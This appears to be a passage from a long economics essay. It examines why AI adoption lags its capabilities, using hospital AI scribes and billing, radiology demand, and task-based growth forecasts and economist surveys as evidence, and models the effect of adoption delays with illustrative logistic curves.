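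| Use of AI | Hospitals using it in 2025 | Likely effect on income |
|---|---|---|
| Writing notes from conversations | 73% | More billing |
| Predicting risks for inpatients | 70% | Lower costs when the price of a stay is fixed |
| Helping to interpret images | 55% | Faster work, and a doctor still bills for it |
| Suggesting billing codes | 45% | More billing |
| Chatbots for patients | 32% | Possibly fewer visits |

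Income could explain part of the ranking, since the most common tool increases billing and the least common could reduce it. But if income were all that mattered, more hospitals would use AI to suggest billing codes than to predict which inpatients will get worse. Safety could also explain part of the ranking, because a doctor can correct a bad note before signing it, but a patient may act on a chatbot's bad advice. The survey did not ask about AI that diagnoses or treats patients without a doctor, which would threaten the most income.

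### AI scribes

An AI scribe records a doctor's conversation with a patient and drafts a note, which the doctor checks and signs. Demand has come largely from clinicians who want less paperwork, according to *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, an account of the Cleveland Clinic's experience.

AI scribes save clinicians a modest amount of time. One study compared more than 1,800 clinicians who used scribes with 6,770 who did not (Mass General Brigham, *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*). The users spent 16 fewer minutes on notes for every eight scheduled hours (*Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*). A randomised trial found that scribes saved clinicians about 22 minutes a day and left them less exhausted (Consultant360, *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*).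 Another randomised trial tested two products with 238 doctors (*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, 2025). UCLA Health described its results as promising for both paperwork and well-being (*UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*).

Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, looked at billing by 1,565 doctors at the University of California, San Francisco, 698 of whom adopted AI scribes. Each week, adopters billed 1.81 more RVUs and saw 0.8 more patients than the other doctors. Insurers did not reject more of their claims. At Medicare's prices, the extra billing was worth $3,044 a year per doctor, or about $254 a month, which would cover a scribe that cost $200 a month and leave about $54.

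The two groups' billing had followed similar paths before the adopters got their scribes, which makes the comparison more convincing. But doctors chose whether to use the tool, and those most eager to see more patients may have adopted it first. UCSF also notes that the researchers could not tell whether doctors were providing more care or describing the same care differently. If scribes only record work that doctors were already doing, hospitals earn more without providing more care.

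Another health system gained $1,004 a month per provider, according to PHTI figures that Bruce (2026) reports in *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs*. Private insurers usually pay more than Medicare, which may explain part of the difference. Trilliant Health's *Increased outpatient coding intensity following hospital adoption of AI enabled scribing* examined insurance claims from six health systems and found that the systems billed for more complex care after adopting scribes.

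Insurers say they are paying for care that patients did not need or receive. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents insurers, linked about $2.3 billion of spending to AI-assisted billing. For example, it said some hospitals diagnosed more new mothers with severe anaemia without giving many of them the expected treatment. A later Blue Cross study estimated that AI-assisted coding added $942 million in costs through 2025 (Emerson, 2026, *Hospitals say they’re losing the AI billing war*). The American Hospital Association calls such accusations unsubstantiated in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) and attributes part of the increase to older, sicker patients.

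The size of the effect is still unclear. Americans spend more than $5 trillion a year on health care, so $2.3 billion is less than 0.05% of the total. Yet Axios' *How AI is making health care even less affordable* (2026) reports that the consultancy PwC expects employers' medical costs to rise by 9% next year and names AI documentation as one of the largest causes. These estimates are hard to reconcile unless the effect on billing has grown rapidly. The US government's auditor, the GAO, calls the overall effect on spending uncertain in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026), and a nationwide study involving the University of Minnesota School of Public Health is under way.

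American payment rules only partly explain why AI scribes are popular. *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes* (Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,295 clinicians who used an AI scribe in a European health system.

### Tools that remove visits

Treating high blood pressure is a good candidate for automation because doctors can measure the result and already have effective drugs. Patients traditionally bring their readings to an appointment, where a clinician adjusts the dose. AI could instead monitor readings taken at home and propose a new dose for the clinician to approve, or eventually change the dose itself.

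Mass General Brigham, a large nonprofit health system, built a programme in which staff without medical licences followed an algorithm under pharmacists' supervision. The results were promising, but the programme was hard to expand, partly because the health system had no lasting way to get paid for it. One clinician at PHTI's workshop complained that reviewing readings between appointments took time that could be spent on billable visits.

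Some providers receive a fixed sum per patient, called capitation, and should welcome tools that remove visits. But most providers deal with several insurers that pay in different ways. Suppose each visit costs a clinic $60 in staff time and brings in $100 under fee-for-service. When AI removes a visit, the clinic saves $60 if the patient is on a fixed payment but loses $40 if the patient is on fee-for-service. If both kinds of patient visit equally often, at least 40% must be on fixed payments for the clinic to avoid losing money, before counting the cost of the AI.

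Even organisations whose contracts reward them for controlling patients' total costs have been slow to adopt digital tools. In a survey of 276 such organisations cited by PHTI, only a third had adopted them for a major chronic condition, and they used them alongside ordinary care. The study was about opioid addiction and dates from 2023, so it is weak evidence about today's AI. In Shryock's *Why fee-for-service could push AI's health care costs up, not down* (2026), PHTI's director, Caroline Pearson, calls the slow uptake "a bit of a mystery". Her best explanation is that these organisations need proof that a tool improves health and saves money, and they have not found the evidence convincing. By contrast, a hospital paid by fee-for-service can buy a scribe simply because it raises revenue.

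### How electronic health records spread

The spread of electronic health records shows how much a change in payment can affect adoption. In 2008 about 9% of American hospitals had even a basic electronic system. The HITECH Act of 2009 offered hospitals extra Medicare and Medicaid payments, starting in 2011, for using approved systems, and later cut Medicare payments to hospitals that did not use them. By 2015 about 84% of hospitals had at least a basic system.

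Some of this growth would have happened anyway as the systems improved, so Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha compared hospitals that qualified for the payments with those that did not, such as psychiatric hospitals. After the payments began, adoption rose by about 14 percentage points a year at qualifying hospitals and about 3 points a year at the others. The payments probably caused most of the difference, though general hospitals may also have had more use for the systems.

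Hospitals have taken up generative AI even faster without a comparable subsidy. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* found that 31.5% had connected it to their records in 2024, and Richwine and colleagues found that 61% had done so in 2025. Counting tools not connected to records, the 2025 figure was 77%. However, adding an AI scribe is much easier than replacing every paper chart.

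The earlier investment also makes AI easier to adopt. Hospitals that used Epic, the market leader in records software, were 20 percentage points more likely to use generative AI than those with other suppliers. A hospital can now switch on an AI feature in software its doctors already use, which was impossible when their notes were on paper.

### Why radiologists are still in demand

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. But radiologists' pay has risen and demand for them is growing. The Neiman Health Policy Institute, which studies radiology, counted about 37,500 radiologists serving Medicare patients in 2023. In 2025 American programmes offered about 1,200 training posts in diagnostic radiology, a record.

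Hospitals are also short of the technologists who operate the scanners. Jones (2026) reports in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* that the San Francisco Bay Area needs 600 more. Hinton's prediction was about radiologists, but the shortage of technologists shows that demand for scans remains strong.

The success argument would attribute this to radiologists protecting their income. That explanation is somewhat plausible where AI could work alone. Diagnostic Imaging's *Could Autonomous AI Lead to 'Dramatic Shifts in Compensation' for Breast Radiologists?* (2026) reports radiologist Wendie Berg's warning that such AI could sharply change the pay of breast specialists, most of whom now earn according to how much work they do. But the same pay system encourages them to use AI that only helps them read faster. A radiologist who reads 60 scans a day instead of 50, at the same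 fee per scan, earns 20% more.

Early tools often did not save time. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that tools for detection and triage (deciding which cases are urgent) can slow radiologists down, because radiologists must check for false alerts. Suppose 10 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and a tool flags nine of them, along with 50 scans that show no bleed. The radiologist must check the 59 flagged scans and still read the other 941, one of which contains the missed bleed. The tool may save a life by moving urgent scans to the front of the queue, but it does not reduce the number of scans to read.

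Other explanations have nothing to do with pay. An ageing population needs more scans, and doctors may order more when results come back sooner. Radiologists also perform biopsies and advise other doctors, and the law usually requires one of them to sign the report. In Britain's National Health Service, most radiologists earn salaries, so they would not lose a fee for each scan that AI read. Yet the Royal College of Radiologists has reported a shortfall of around 30%, so fee-for-service income cannot be the main reason Britain still needs them.

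### From simulated cases to real clinics

Medical AI's capabilities have advanced much further than its use. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that works through a simulated case by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for general physicians who could consult reference materials. Microsoft AI reports in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) that on more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

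*The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) describes an earlier version of the work, in which the system solved up to 85% of the journal's cases, more than four times the physicians' rate. Those physicians had to work without reference materials, so the new comparison is fairer. It is strong evidence that AI can reason through a diagnosis better than a generalist when someone has already assembled the facts of the case. Clinic staff have to gather those facts themselves when patients forget symptoms and tests go missing, and a nurse has to notice that someone looks ill.

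A company trying to sell such a system to clinics would face further obstacles. Discoveries in Health Policy (2026) lists questions that buyers and investors ask, including whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed the tool, whether it fits into electronic records, and whether it has a billing code and a Medicare price. These hurdles are separate, so FDA approval does not oblige an insurer to pay for a tool, and a billing code does not make an unapproved tool legal to use.

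Liability is another obstacle to adoption. Pearson says an AI tool that prescribes drugs generally has to operate under a doctor's malpractice insurance, so the doctor is responsible for decisions by software he or she cannot inspect. Doctors would like vendors to take on this risk, but in most cases there is no established legal way to arrange this. Brady (2026) explains in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* that even AI scribes can lead to lawsuits, because their mistakes are hard to spot.

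Clinics would also have to reorganise. If AI orders tests before the patient sees a doctor, the clinic must decide who approves the tests, who reads the results at night and who calls the patient. Like a law firm, it would have to do this work before seeing any benefit.

### Patients who ask a chatbot first

Patients can avoid most of these obstacles by asking a chatbot themselves. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. That figure includes questions about diet and exercise, so it does not measure how many people used ChatGPT instead of seeing a doctor. Microsoft's assistant also has health features, which Microsoft AI's *Our values in operation* presents as a way to help millions of people.

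A survey of hospitals doesn't count patients' own use of chatbots. If a mother learns from a chatbot that her child's rash is harmless and stays at home, AI has replaced a visit without any clinic adopting it. A chatbot can also create visits by persuading people to have a worrying symptom checked. Suppose 100 people ask about chest pain, and 30 of them had planned to see a doctor. If 10 of the 30 stay at home and 20 of the others decide to go, visits rise from 30 to 40. Researchers would have to follow patients to learn which effect is larger.

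A chatbot can suggest an antibiotic or a scan, but a patient usually needs a licensed professional to order either one. Utah is testing an exception through a pilot programme in which the company Doctronic uses AI to prescribe medication. Pearson says insurers would pay for these prescriptions directly, so the doctor would no longer collect the fee.

### How much of the delay comes from profit

High profits probably explain very little of the delay in adopting AI at hospitals. The most profitable hospitals are more likely to use AI, and many struggling ones have little money to reorganise around it. Profit more plausibly slows adoption among well-paid specialists whose work AI could do alone, though most of the evidence is about their incentives rather than tools they have blocked.

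Payment rules explain more, especially about which tools hospitals choose. They help explain why scribes spread quickly while blood pressure programmes struggled. The HITECH payments show that money tied directly to a technology can greatly speed up its adoption, but slow uptake among organisations with fixed payments suggests that payment reform alone would not be enough. For AI that treats patients without a doctor, approval and liability matter most, because a clinic cannot use an illegal tool even if it would be profitable.

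In July 2026, Medicare began an experiment that could help separate these causes. Its ten-year ACCESS programme pays more than 150 organisations to manage chronic conditions, and holds back half the money until patients' health improves. The rates are low, which favours companies that automate much of the work. Participants cannot bill Medicare separately for the same patients, so PHTI expects the programme to attract new entrants more than established clinics. Katie Gilfillan of HFMA, an association for health care finance staff, worries that it will split care between these companies and patients' usual doctors.

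If payment is the main obstacle, ACCESS companies should soon need far fewer clinicians per patient than ordinary clinics treating the same conditions. If they need nearly as many, the more likely obstacles are approval, liability or the limits of the tools.

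## How economic forecasts account for adoption

Many economists forecast AI's effect on national output by dividing the economy into tasks, such as drafting a contract or reading a scan, and estimating how much cheaper AI will make each one. They rarely follow individual firms. Most of their forecasts allow for some delay in adoption, contrary to the fourth premise of the success argument, which is that they leave it out. But they apply much the same delay to a struggling retailer as to a rich law firm.

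### The task-based calculation

Suppose an economy spends 2% of its income on reviewing documents, and AI cuts the cost of that work by 30%. The economy saves 0.6% of its income, so it can produce about 0.6% more with the same workers and equipment. A tool that cut the cost of translating poetry by 90% would hardly matter, because the economy spends so little on it. Adding up the savings across all tasks gives the gain in total factor productivity:

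gain = share of tasks AI can affect × share of those that are profitable to automate × average cost saving

The shares are shares of spending, so a task counts for more if the economy spends more on it.

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel Prize in 2024, made the best-known calculation of this kind in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). It covers ten years and uses four numbers:

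- AI can affect about 20% of tasks. This figure comes from research that rated whether a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time a task takes.
- Firms can profitably automate 23% of those tasks within ten years. Acemoglu borrowed this figure from a study of computer vision, which is AI that interprets images.
- AI saves 27% of labour costs. This is the average of two experiments, in which AI made customer support workers 14% more productive and cut the time professionals spent on writing tasks by 40%.
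- Wages make up about 57% of the cost of the affected work.

Acemoglu estimates that in an economy that spends $100, AI can affect $20 of the work, and firms can profitably automate $4.60 of it. Wages account for $2.62 of that, and saving 27% of those wages comes to $0.71. Total factor productivity therefore rises by 0.71% over ten years, or about 0.07% a year. He then lowers the ten-year figure to about 0.55% because the experiments behind the 27% figure covered tasks that are fairly easy for AI to learn, and he expects smaller savings on harder ones.

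In June 2026 Acemoglu was still using the 0.55% figure, according to MEXC's *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (2026), a reprint of an interview in Fortune. He expected GDP to rise more than productivity, by 1% to 1.5%, because firms also invest more when new equipment earns a better return.

### Where slow adoption enters

This calculation accounts for adoption through the 23% figure. The computer vision study estimated whether a firm would save money by replacing workers' visual checks with an AI system, given the cost of building and running it. In its example, a small bakery has five bakers who spend part of their day checking ingredients. An AI system could save the bakery about $14,000 a year in wages, but would cost far more than that, so the bakery is better off having its bakers continue the checks.

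The 23% therefore excludes firms for which AI costs too much, but not firms that would save money and still don't adopt it. Acemoglu's method would treat a third of the twenty-partner law firm's work as profitable to automate, because the software costs less than the lawyers it replaces. The method leaves out the fees the partners would lose if they kept billing by the hour. It also assumes that no firm passes up savings because it is already comfortable.

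A forecaster could correct this by multiplying the result by a fourth share, the proportion of profitable uses that firms have adopted by the end of the period. Acemoglu in effect sets this share at 100%. His total doesn't depend on when firms adopt within the ten years, so a partnership that waits until year nine counts the same as one that starts in year one. A delay reduces the ten-year gain only if it lasts beyond the tenth year.

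The 23% may also be too low, because computer vision systems often have to be built for one job, whereas a firm can use the same language model for contracts, emails and spreadsheets. If firms can profitably automate 46% of the affected tasks but automate only half of those within ten years, the forecast stays at 0.71%. Acemoglu's total could therefore be right even if he is wrong about both costs and firms' behaviour.

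Acemoglu expects adoption to be slow. In *Will AI Replace Workers?*, an essay from July 2026, he predicts that AI will be able to take over less than 5% of work completely within ten years. He expects this partly because AI is not yet reliable or general enough to do whole jobs, and partly because organisations have to make many changes to use it, which they can do only gradually. He gives the example of Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a dictation program that was already 95% accurate in 1997. Consumers got little benefit from the technology for the next two decades because of corporate takeovers, poor choices of market and compatibility problems.

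None of those problems arose because customers were profitable enough to delay adoption. Acemoglu is cautious even though he says there is "no doubt" that current models have impressive capabilities, in a post that Gans (2026) reprints in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*.

### Other models

Other economists get much larger numbers from similar arithmetic. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) summarises several of these forecasts before presenting its own survey. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimated in 2024 that AI would add 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity, depending on how many tasks firms can profitably automate and how many firms adopt AI. High inputs can produce a figure in that range. If AI can affect 68% of tasks, and firms automate 80% of those and save 40% of the wages, the gain is 12.4%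 over ten years, or about 1.2 points a year.

Aghion and Bunel also compared AI with earlier technologies, including the productivity booms that followed electricity in the 1920s and computers in the 1990s. Growth rates from those booms already reflect firms' reluctance to adopt, because they were measured across whole economies. But American cities had electric power from the 1880s, so the 1920s boom came about forty years after the technology. Anyone who applies the growth rates of the 1920s to the next decade assumes that AI has already passed through its slow early period.

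Economists at the OECD estimated gains of 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year. They based their assumptions about adoption over ten years on the spread of earlier technologies, and tried slower and faster paths. Their model also divides the economy into sectors that AI affects to different degrees. If AI makes legal advice cheaper but not haircuts, people may spend a larger share of their income on haircuts, which shrinks the gain to the whole economy. A later OECD study put the effect on output per worker at 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year in the countries most exposed to AI. In these models, a sector's exposure depends on the kind of work it does, so a bank with dangerous rivals would have the same exposure as a bank with none.

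The Penn Wharton Budget Model, which a University of Pennsylvania group uses to study economic policy, projects that AI will gradually raise productivity and GDP, with gains of 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075. That adds about 0.15 percentage points a year to growth over the first decade but only about 0.05 over the following forty years. Growth speeds up while firms are adopting AI and slows once few are left to adopt it. In this kind of model, a longer delay in adoption would mainly postpone the faster growth.

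Epoch AI's GATE model, published in 2025, starts with investment in computer chips and better software, which let AI perform a growing share of tasks. AI workers then produce more output, some of which pays for more chips, and this loop can produce extremely rapid growth. Building chips and data centres takes time and money in the model, but no firm puts off using AI that can already do the work. GATE does not represent specific kinds of organisations, such as law firms or hospitals, and it leaves out delays caused by regulation or by firms' habits.

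People who expect very rapid growth may still think such delays matter. Karger and colleagues report that Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, two of the researchers behind GATE, gave roughly even odds of "explosive growth" by 2100 if AI that can broadly replace human labour is developed. They listed regulation among the things that could prevent it. Those odds therefore reflect their uncertainty about regulation, although GATE leaves regulation out.

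### What economists expect from very capable AI

Forecasters who do not use a formal model can include any delay they think likely. Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took about eight hours to complete. Respondents gave forecasts for 2030 and 2050, first on the basis of everything they believed and then for three levels of AI capability in 2030:

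- **Slow progress:** AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate progress:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can.
- **Rapid progress:** AI outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks, including all freelance software engineers, paralegals and customer service agents.

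In the survey, an ability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do now. The researchers told respondents that the scenarios described what AI could do, not how widely firms would use it, and that regulation, social norms or the difficulty of integrating AI could delay its use. The survey is therefore unusually clear in separating forecasts of capability from forecasts of deployment.

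On average, economists gave slow progress a 38.6% chance, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14.0%. Even with rapid progress, they expected growth to rise only modestly from its current rate of about 2.4%. The table gives each group's median forecast of average annual GDP growth over the five years before the date shown.

| Group | All things considered, 2030 | Rapid progress, 2030 | All things considered, 2050 | Rapid progress, 2050 |
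|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Growth of 3.5% a year would still make the American economy 25% bigger in 2050 than the economists' main forecast implies. But that rate is far below the 30% a year that some writers consider possible, and the economy grew by about 4% a year between 1951 and 1973 without AI. The economists' 2.5% forecast for 2030 is higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with, so they expect AI to have some effect.

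When asked directly about use, economists estimated that generative AI would assist with 10.1% of working hours in 2030, up from 3.35% in 2024. They expected 24.2% if AI progress was rapid. They therefore thought AI could be better than people at most tasks and still play no part in about three-quarters of working hours. For 2050, again assuming rapid progress, economists expected 62% and superforecasters expected 33%. These answers imply that adoption will lag far behind capability, perhaps by decades.

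Economists most often cited slow and uneven diffusion as the reason such capable AI would raise growth so little. They pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to make a measurable difference to productivity. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey, some said businesses take time to integrate new tools and people would remain a bottleneck in some sectors. Others expected shortages of energy and chips, or thought trade wars and an ageing population would cancel out part of the gain.

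These main themes do not include comfortable profits. One respondent came closest to the success argument by mentioning "costly retooling" and "brittle deployment in complex domains", which resemble switchover disruption, but did not suggest that high margins would make the problem worse.

The survey has some weaknesses as a guide to what economists think. The researchers invited 4,866 economists and AI experts, but only 147 finished the survey, and some of those did not meet the inclusion criteria. Only two of the 69 economists came from a group of especially well-known economists, such as Nobel laureates. Adjusting the economists' answers for experience and region made little difference, but the researchers could not adjust for how interested respondents were in the subject. They also note that the survey displayed past growth rates prominently, which may have pulled forecasts towards those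 rates.

The last responses came in February 2026, before that year's later advances in AI. Another panel surveyed that month thought rapid progress was more likely, but its economic forecasts were much the same.

### Disagreement about pace and disagreement about effects

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic impact mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. But Karger and colleagues found that economists disagree more about what capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it will arrive.

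Economists' growth forecasts can differ because they disagree about how likely rapid AI progress is, or about how fast the economy will grow with and without it. Two imaginary economists, Anna and Ben, agree that growth will be 3.5% a year with rapid progress and 2.5% without it. Anna gives rapid progress a 5% chance and Ben gives it 35%, so on average they expect growth of about 2.6% and 2.9%. Two others, Carla and David, both give rapid progress a 15% chance. Carla expects 3.5% growth with it and 2% without it, while David expects 5.5% and 3%, so their averages are about 2.2% and 3.4%.

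Karger and colleagues used the ranges that economists gave around their forecasts to work out how likely each one thought different growth rates were. They then measured the variance of all these possible outcomes, which is a measure of how spread out they are, and divided it into four parts. For growth in the years to 2030, the shares were:

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth at a given level of AI | 78.7% |
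| Disagreement among economists about growth at a given level of AI | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which level AI will reach | 4.9% |
| Disagreement among economists about which level AI will reach | 0.3% |

Disagreement about AI's effects mattered more than fifty times as much as disagreement about its pace. Forecasts of labour force participation and inequality showed the same pattern. Economists' uncertainty about their own forecasts mattered even more than their disagreements with each other. A typical economist thought growth to 2030 could be anywhere from 1% to 4%, and the range was wider if AI progressed rapidly.

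Economists disagree about the pace of AI despite the 0.3% figure. A quarter of them gave slow progress less than a 17% chance, and another quarter gave it at least 60%. This disagreement has little effect on their growth forecasts because they expect fairly similar growth in every scenario, with medians of 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3%. If Anna and Ben both expected 20% growth with rapid progress, the same disagreement about AI would have a large effect, and their average forecasts would be 3.4% and 8.6%.

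The result therefore depends partly on the economists' belief that the economy will absorb AI slowly. Cunningham could be right about a debate that includes people who expect explosive growth, and Karger and colleagues could also be right about the economists they surveyed.

The method also counts some disagreement about the pace of AI progress as disagreement about its effects. Respondents gave full ranges only for rapid progress and for their overall forecasts, so the researchers had to combine slow and moderate progress into one scenario. Two economists can then seem to disagree about the effects of the same AI when one expects slow progress and the other expects moderate progress. This probably doesn't change the conclusion. Judging by the median forecasts, raising the chance of slow progress from 17% to 60% would lower expected growth by only about a quarter of a percentage point. That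 is less than the 0.8-point spread in economists' forecasts for moderate progress alone, the middle half of which ran from 2.2% to 3.0%.

Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that each scenario combines mental and physical abilities, so two people thinking about "rapid progress" may have pictured different systems. Judging by the written explanations, most respondents who departed from the descriptions did so by expecting software to improve faster than robots.

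If the finding is right, better forecasts of AI capability would settle only a small part of economists' disagreement about growth. But the survey cannot show how much of the rest is about adoption. Economists also disagreed about how many new jobs would replace lost ones, how long productivity would take to rise after firms adopted AI, and how governments would respond.

### Which forecasts include a delay

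The forecasts differ in where they get their assumptions about adoption:

| Forecast | Expected effect | How it treats adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 points a year on productivity growth | Assumes that firms adopt AI within ten years wherever it cuts costs |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.5 to 1.3 points a year on productivity growth | Assumes it, partly from booms that followed earlier technologies |
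| OECD (2024) | 0.25 to 0.6 points a year on productivity growth | Assumes slower and faster paths based on earlier technologies |
| Penn Wharton | GDP 1.5% higher by 2035 | Assumes that it builds up gradually |
| GATE | Possibly explosive growth | Leaves out delays by firms |
| Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues | GDP growth of 2.5% a year | Leaves it to each respondent's judgment |

Of these forecasts, only GATE clearly fits the claim that forecasters go straight from AI's capabilities to its economic effects. Acemoglu's calculation applies a strict cost test but adds no delay once AI passes it. The OECD and Penn Wharton forecasts and most of the economists' answers include a general lag. None of the forecasts uses data on how firms are adopting AI now to estimate the lag.

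None of these forecasts models incumbents' incentives either. In them, adoption does not depend on a firm's margin, on whether its owners can sell their shares or on whether its clients would leave for a cheaper rival. Some economists do study firms' incentives to automate, but they may worry instead that firms automate too quickly. Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi, whose work Karger and colleagues cite, argue that this can happen because firms ignore the harm to workers who lose their jobs.

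A model of incumbents' incentives would need at least two kinds of firm in each sector, since entrants can adopt AI while incumbents wait. It would also need an estimate of how easily customers switch between them. Igami estimated a model of this kind for disk drives, a single industry with good records of which firms introduced each new generation and when. Nobody has comparable records for law, medicine and finance, and the Census Bureau's surveys do not record firms' profit margins.

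Forecasts based on earlier technologies already include some of the delay caused by incumbents, so a forecaster who adds a separate delay for them risks counting it twice. The extra delay would make a forecast more accurate only if profitable incumbents hold back AI more than they held back those technologies, or if AI's effects are more concentrated than theirs were in sectors where incumbents are well protected. The second condition is plausible, because a great deal of the work that language models do well is in law, finance and medicine, while many of electricity's largest gains came in factories.

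## How far delay by incumbents would shift a forecast

Suppose an economist predicts that AI will raise the output of law firms by 10% by 2036. This forecast could be unreliable in three ways. It could be biased, meaning that forecasts made this way usually come out too high. It could be overconfident if the economist is 90% sure that the gain will be between 8% and 12%, but ranges like this contain the true figure only half the time. Or it could be mistimed, with output rising by 10%, but not until 2041.

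A forecaster can correct a known bias by lowering each forecast, and overconfidence by widening the ranges. An error in timing hardly matters to a government planning for 2060, but it could ruin an investor who has to repay a loan in 2036.

If the success argument is right, a forecast that ignores it will mainly get the timing wrong, because partners who wait five years may still adopt AI in the end. Until they do, the forecast will also be too high for any given date. If nobody knows whether partners will wait two years or twelve, a forecast that gives a single date is overconfident.

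### A five-year delay in three sectors

Suppose, for illustration, that finance, law and medicine produce 17% of a country's output, and that AI will raise their output by 10% once all their firms have fully adopted it. Full adoption in these industries would then add 1.7% to the country's total output.

Suppose also that adoption follows a logistic curve, the usual formula for an S-shaped spread. The share of the full gain that firms have achieved by year *t* is:

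share = 1 / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Here *m* is the midpoint, the year adoption reaches 50%, and *r* is the rate, which sets how steep the curve is. At a rate of 0.5, adoption takes about nine years to rise from 10% to 90%. A forecaster who ignores incumbents' reluctance expects the midpoint in year 8, but it comes in year 13. The table shows how much AI adds to total output in each case.

| | Forecast | Actual | Shortfall |
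|---|---|---|---|
| Year 5 | 0.31% | 0.03% | 0.28% |
| Year 10 | 1.24% | 0.31% | 0.93% |
| Year 20 | 1.70% | 1.65% | 0.05% |

In year 10, the forecast gain for the three sectors is four times too high, which would matter a great deal to investors in law firms. But total output is less than 1% below the forecast. Over ten years, this shortfall lowers growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year, while the typical economist surveyed by Karger and colleagues thought growth to 2030 could be from 1% to 4%. Over the whole delay, the country loses five years of a 1.7% gain, or about one month's output.

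After year 10, the forecast underestimates AI's further contribution instead of overestimating it. It predicts that AI will add another 0.45% to output by year 20, but AI adds 1.34% because the late adopters are catching up.

If AI raised the three sectors' output by 50% instead of 10%, every figure in the table would be five times as large. The shortfall in year 10 would be 4.7%, or almost half a percentage point of growth a year. Delay therefore matters most if AI is very useful. But in the long run it matters much less than misjudging how useful AI is. A forecaster who expected a 10% gain when the true figure was 50% would be wrong by 6.8% of total output in year 20, whereas the delay would account for only 0.2%.

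The rate of 0.5 is close to the recent pace of adoption. According to Kent Applied, the share of American businesses using AI rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. A logistic curve that eventually reached every business would need a rate of about 0.5 to rise that fast. But these figures count any use of AI, and depth of use may grow more slowly. At a rate of 0.25, the same five-year delay would leave output 0.5% lower in year 10 and still 0.17% lower in year 20.

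The example probably overstates how much success delays adoption, because it treats every firm in the three sectors as an incumbent with high profits and loyal clients. Many hospitals barely break even, and large banks face serious competition. If such incumbents do only a third of the three sectors' work, the shortfall in year 10 is about 0.3%.

Some incumbents might never adopt AI. If licensing rules permanently kept AI out of 30% of the work, and there were no delay in the rest, the shortfall in year 20 would be 0.51%, about eleven times the shortfall from a five-year delay. It would never close, so a forecast that missed it would be biased at every date.

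A forecaster who is unsure how long the delay will last can also go wrong by assuming the average delay. Suppose the delay is equally likely to be zero, five or ten years. AI's contribution in year 10 would then be 1.24%, 0.31% or 0.03%, which averages 0.53%. Assuming the average delay of five years would give a forecast of 0.31%, which is too low on average and hides the wide range of possible outcomes. By year 20 the range would have narrowed to between 1.24% and 1.70%, so in this example the longer forecast depends less on the length of the delay.

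### When the work moves to other firms

A delay at incumbents holds back a whole sector only if the work stays with them. Suppose that some of it moves to entrants that already use AI fully, or to clients who do it themselves with AI. The shortfall in year 10 then shrinks quickly:

| Share of work that has moved by year 10 | Shortfall in total output |
|---|---|
| None | 0.93% |
| 20% | 0.65% |
| 40% | 0.38% |
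| 67% | About zero |

Moving 20% of the work to entrants removes 30% of the shortfall, because entrants use AI fully, while the forecast assumed firms would be only 73% of the way to full use. Losing that work may also push the remaining incumbents to adopt AI sooner. If they adopt it two years sooner, the shortfall falls from 0.65% to 0.39%.

Entrants took so much of the disk drive market that incumbents' reluctance did little to delay the change. But automated investment advisers remain small after about fifteen years, and law firms built around AI have not yet reduced large firms' total hours. A 40% shift within ten years would therefore be unusually fast for professions where clients value personal relationships. A 20% shift is easier to imagine, especially in law, where companies can do more of the work themselves.

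In *AI at the Ground-Level for Business*, Pethokoukis (2026) expects many incumbents to learn to integrate AI efficiently, and new firms to integrate it efficiently from the start. Pethokoukis, who writes about economic policy for the American Enterprise Institute think tank, also expects integration to get easier as the technology improves, but advises patience.

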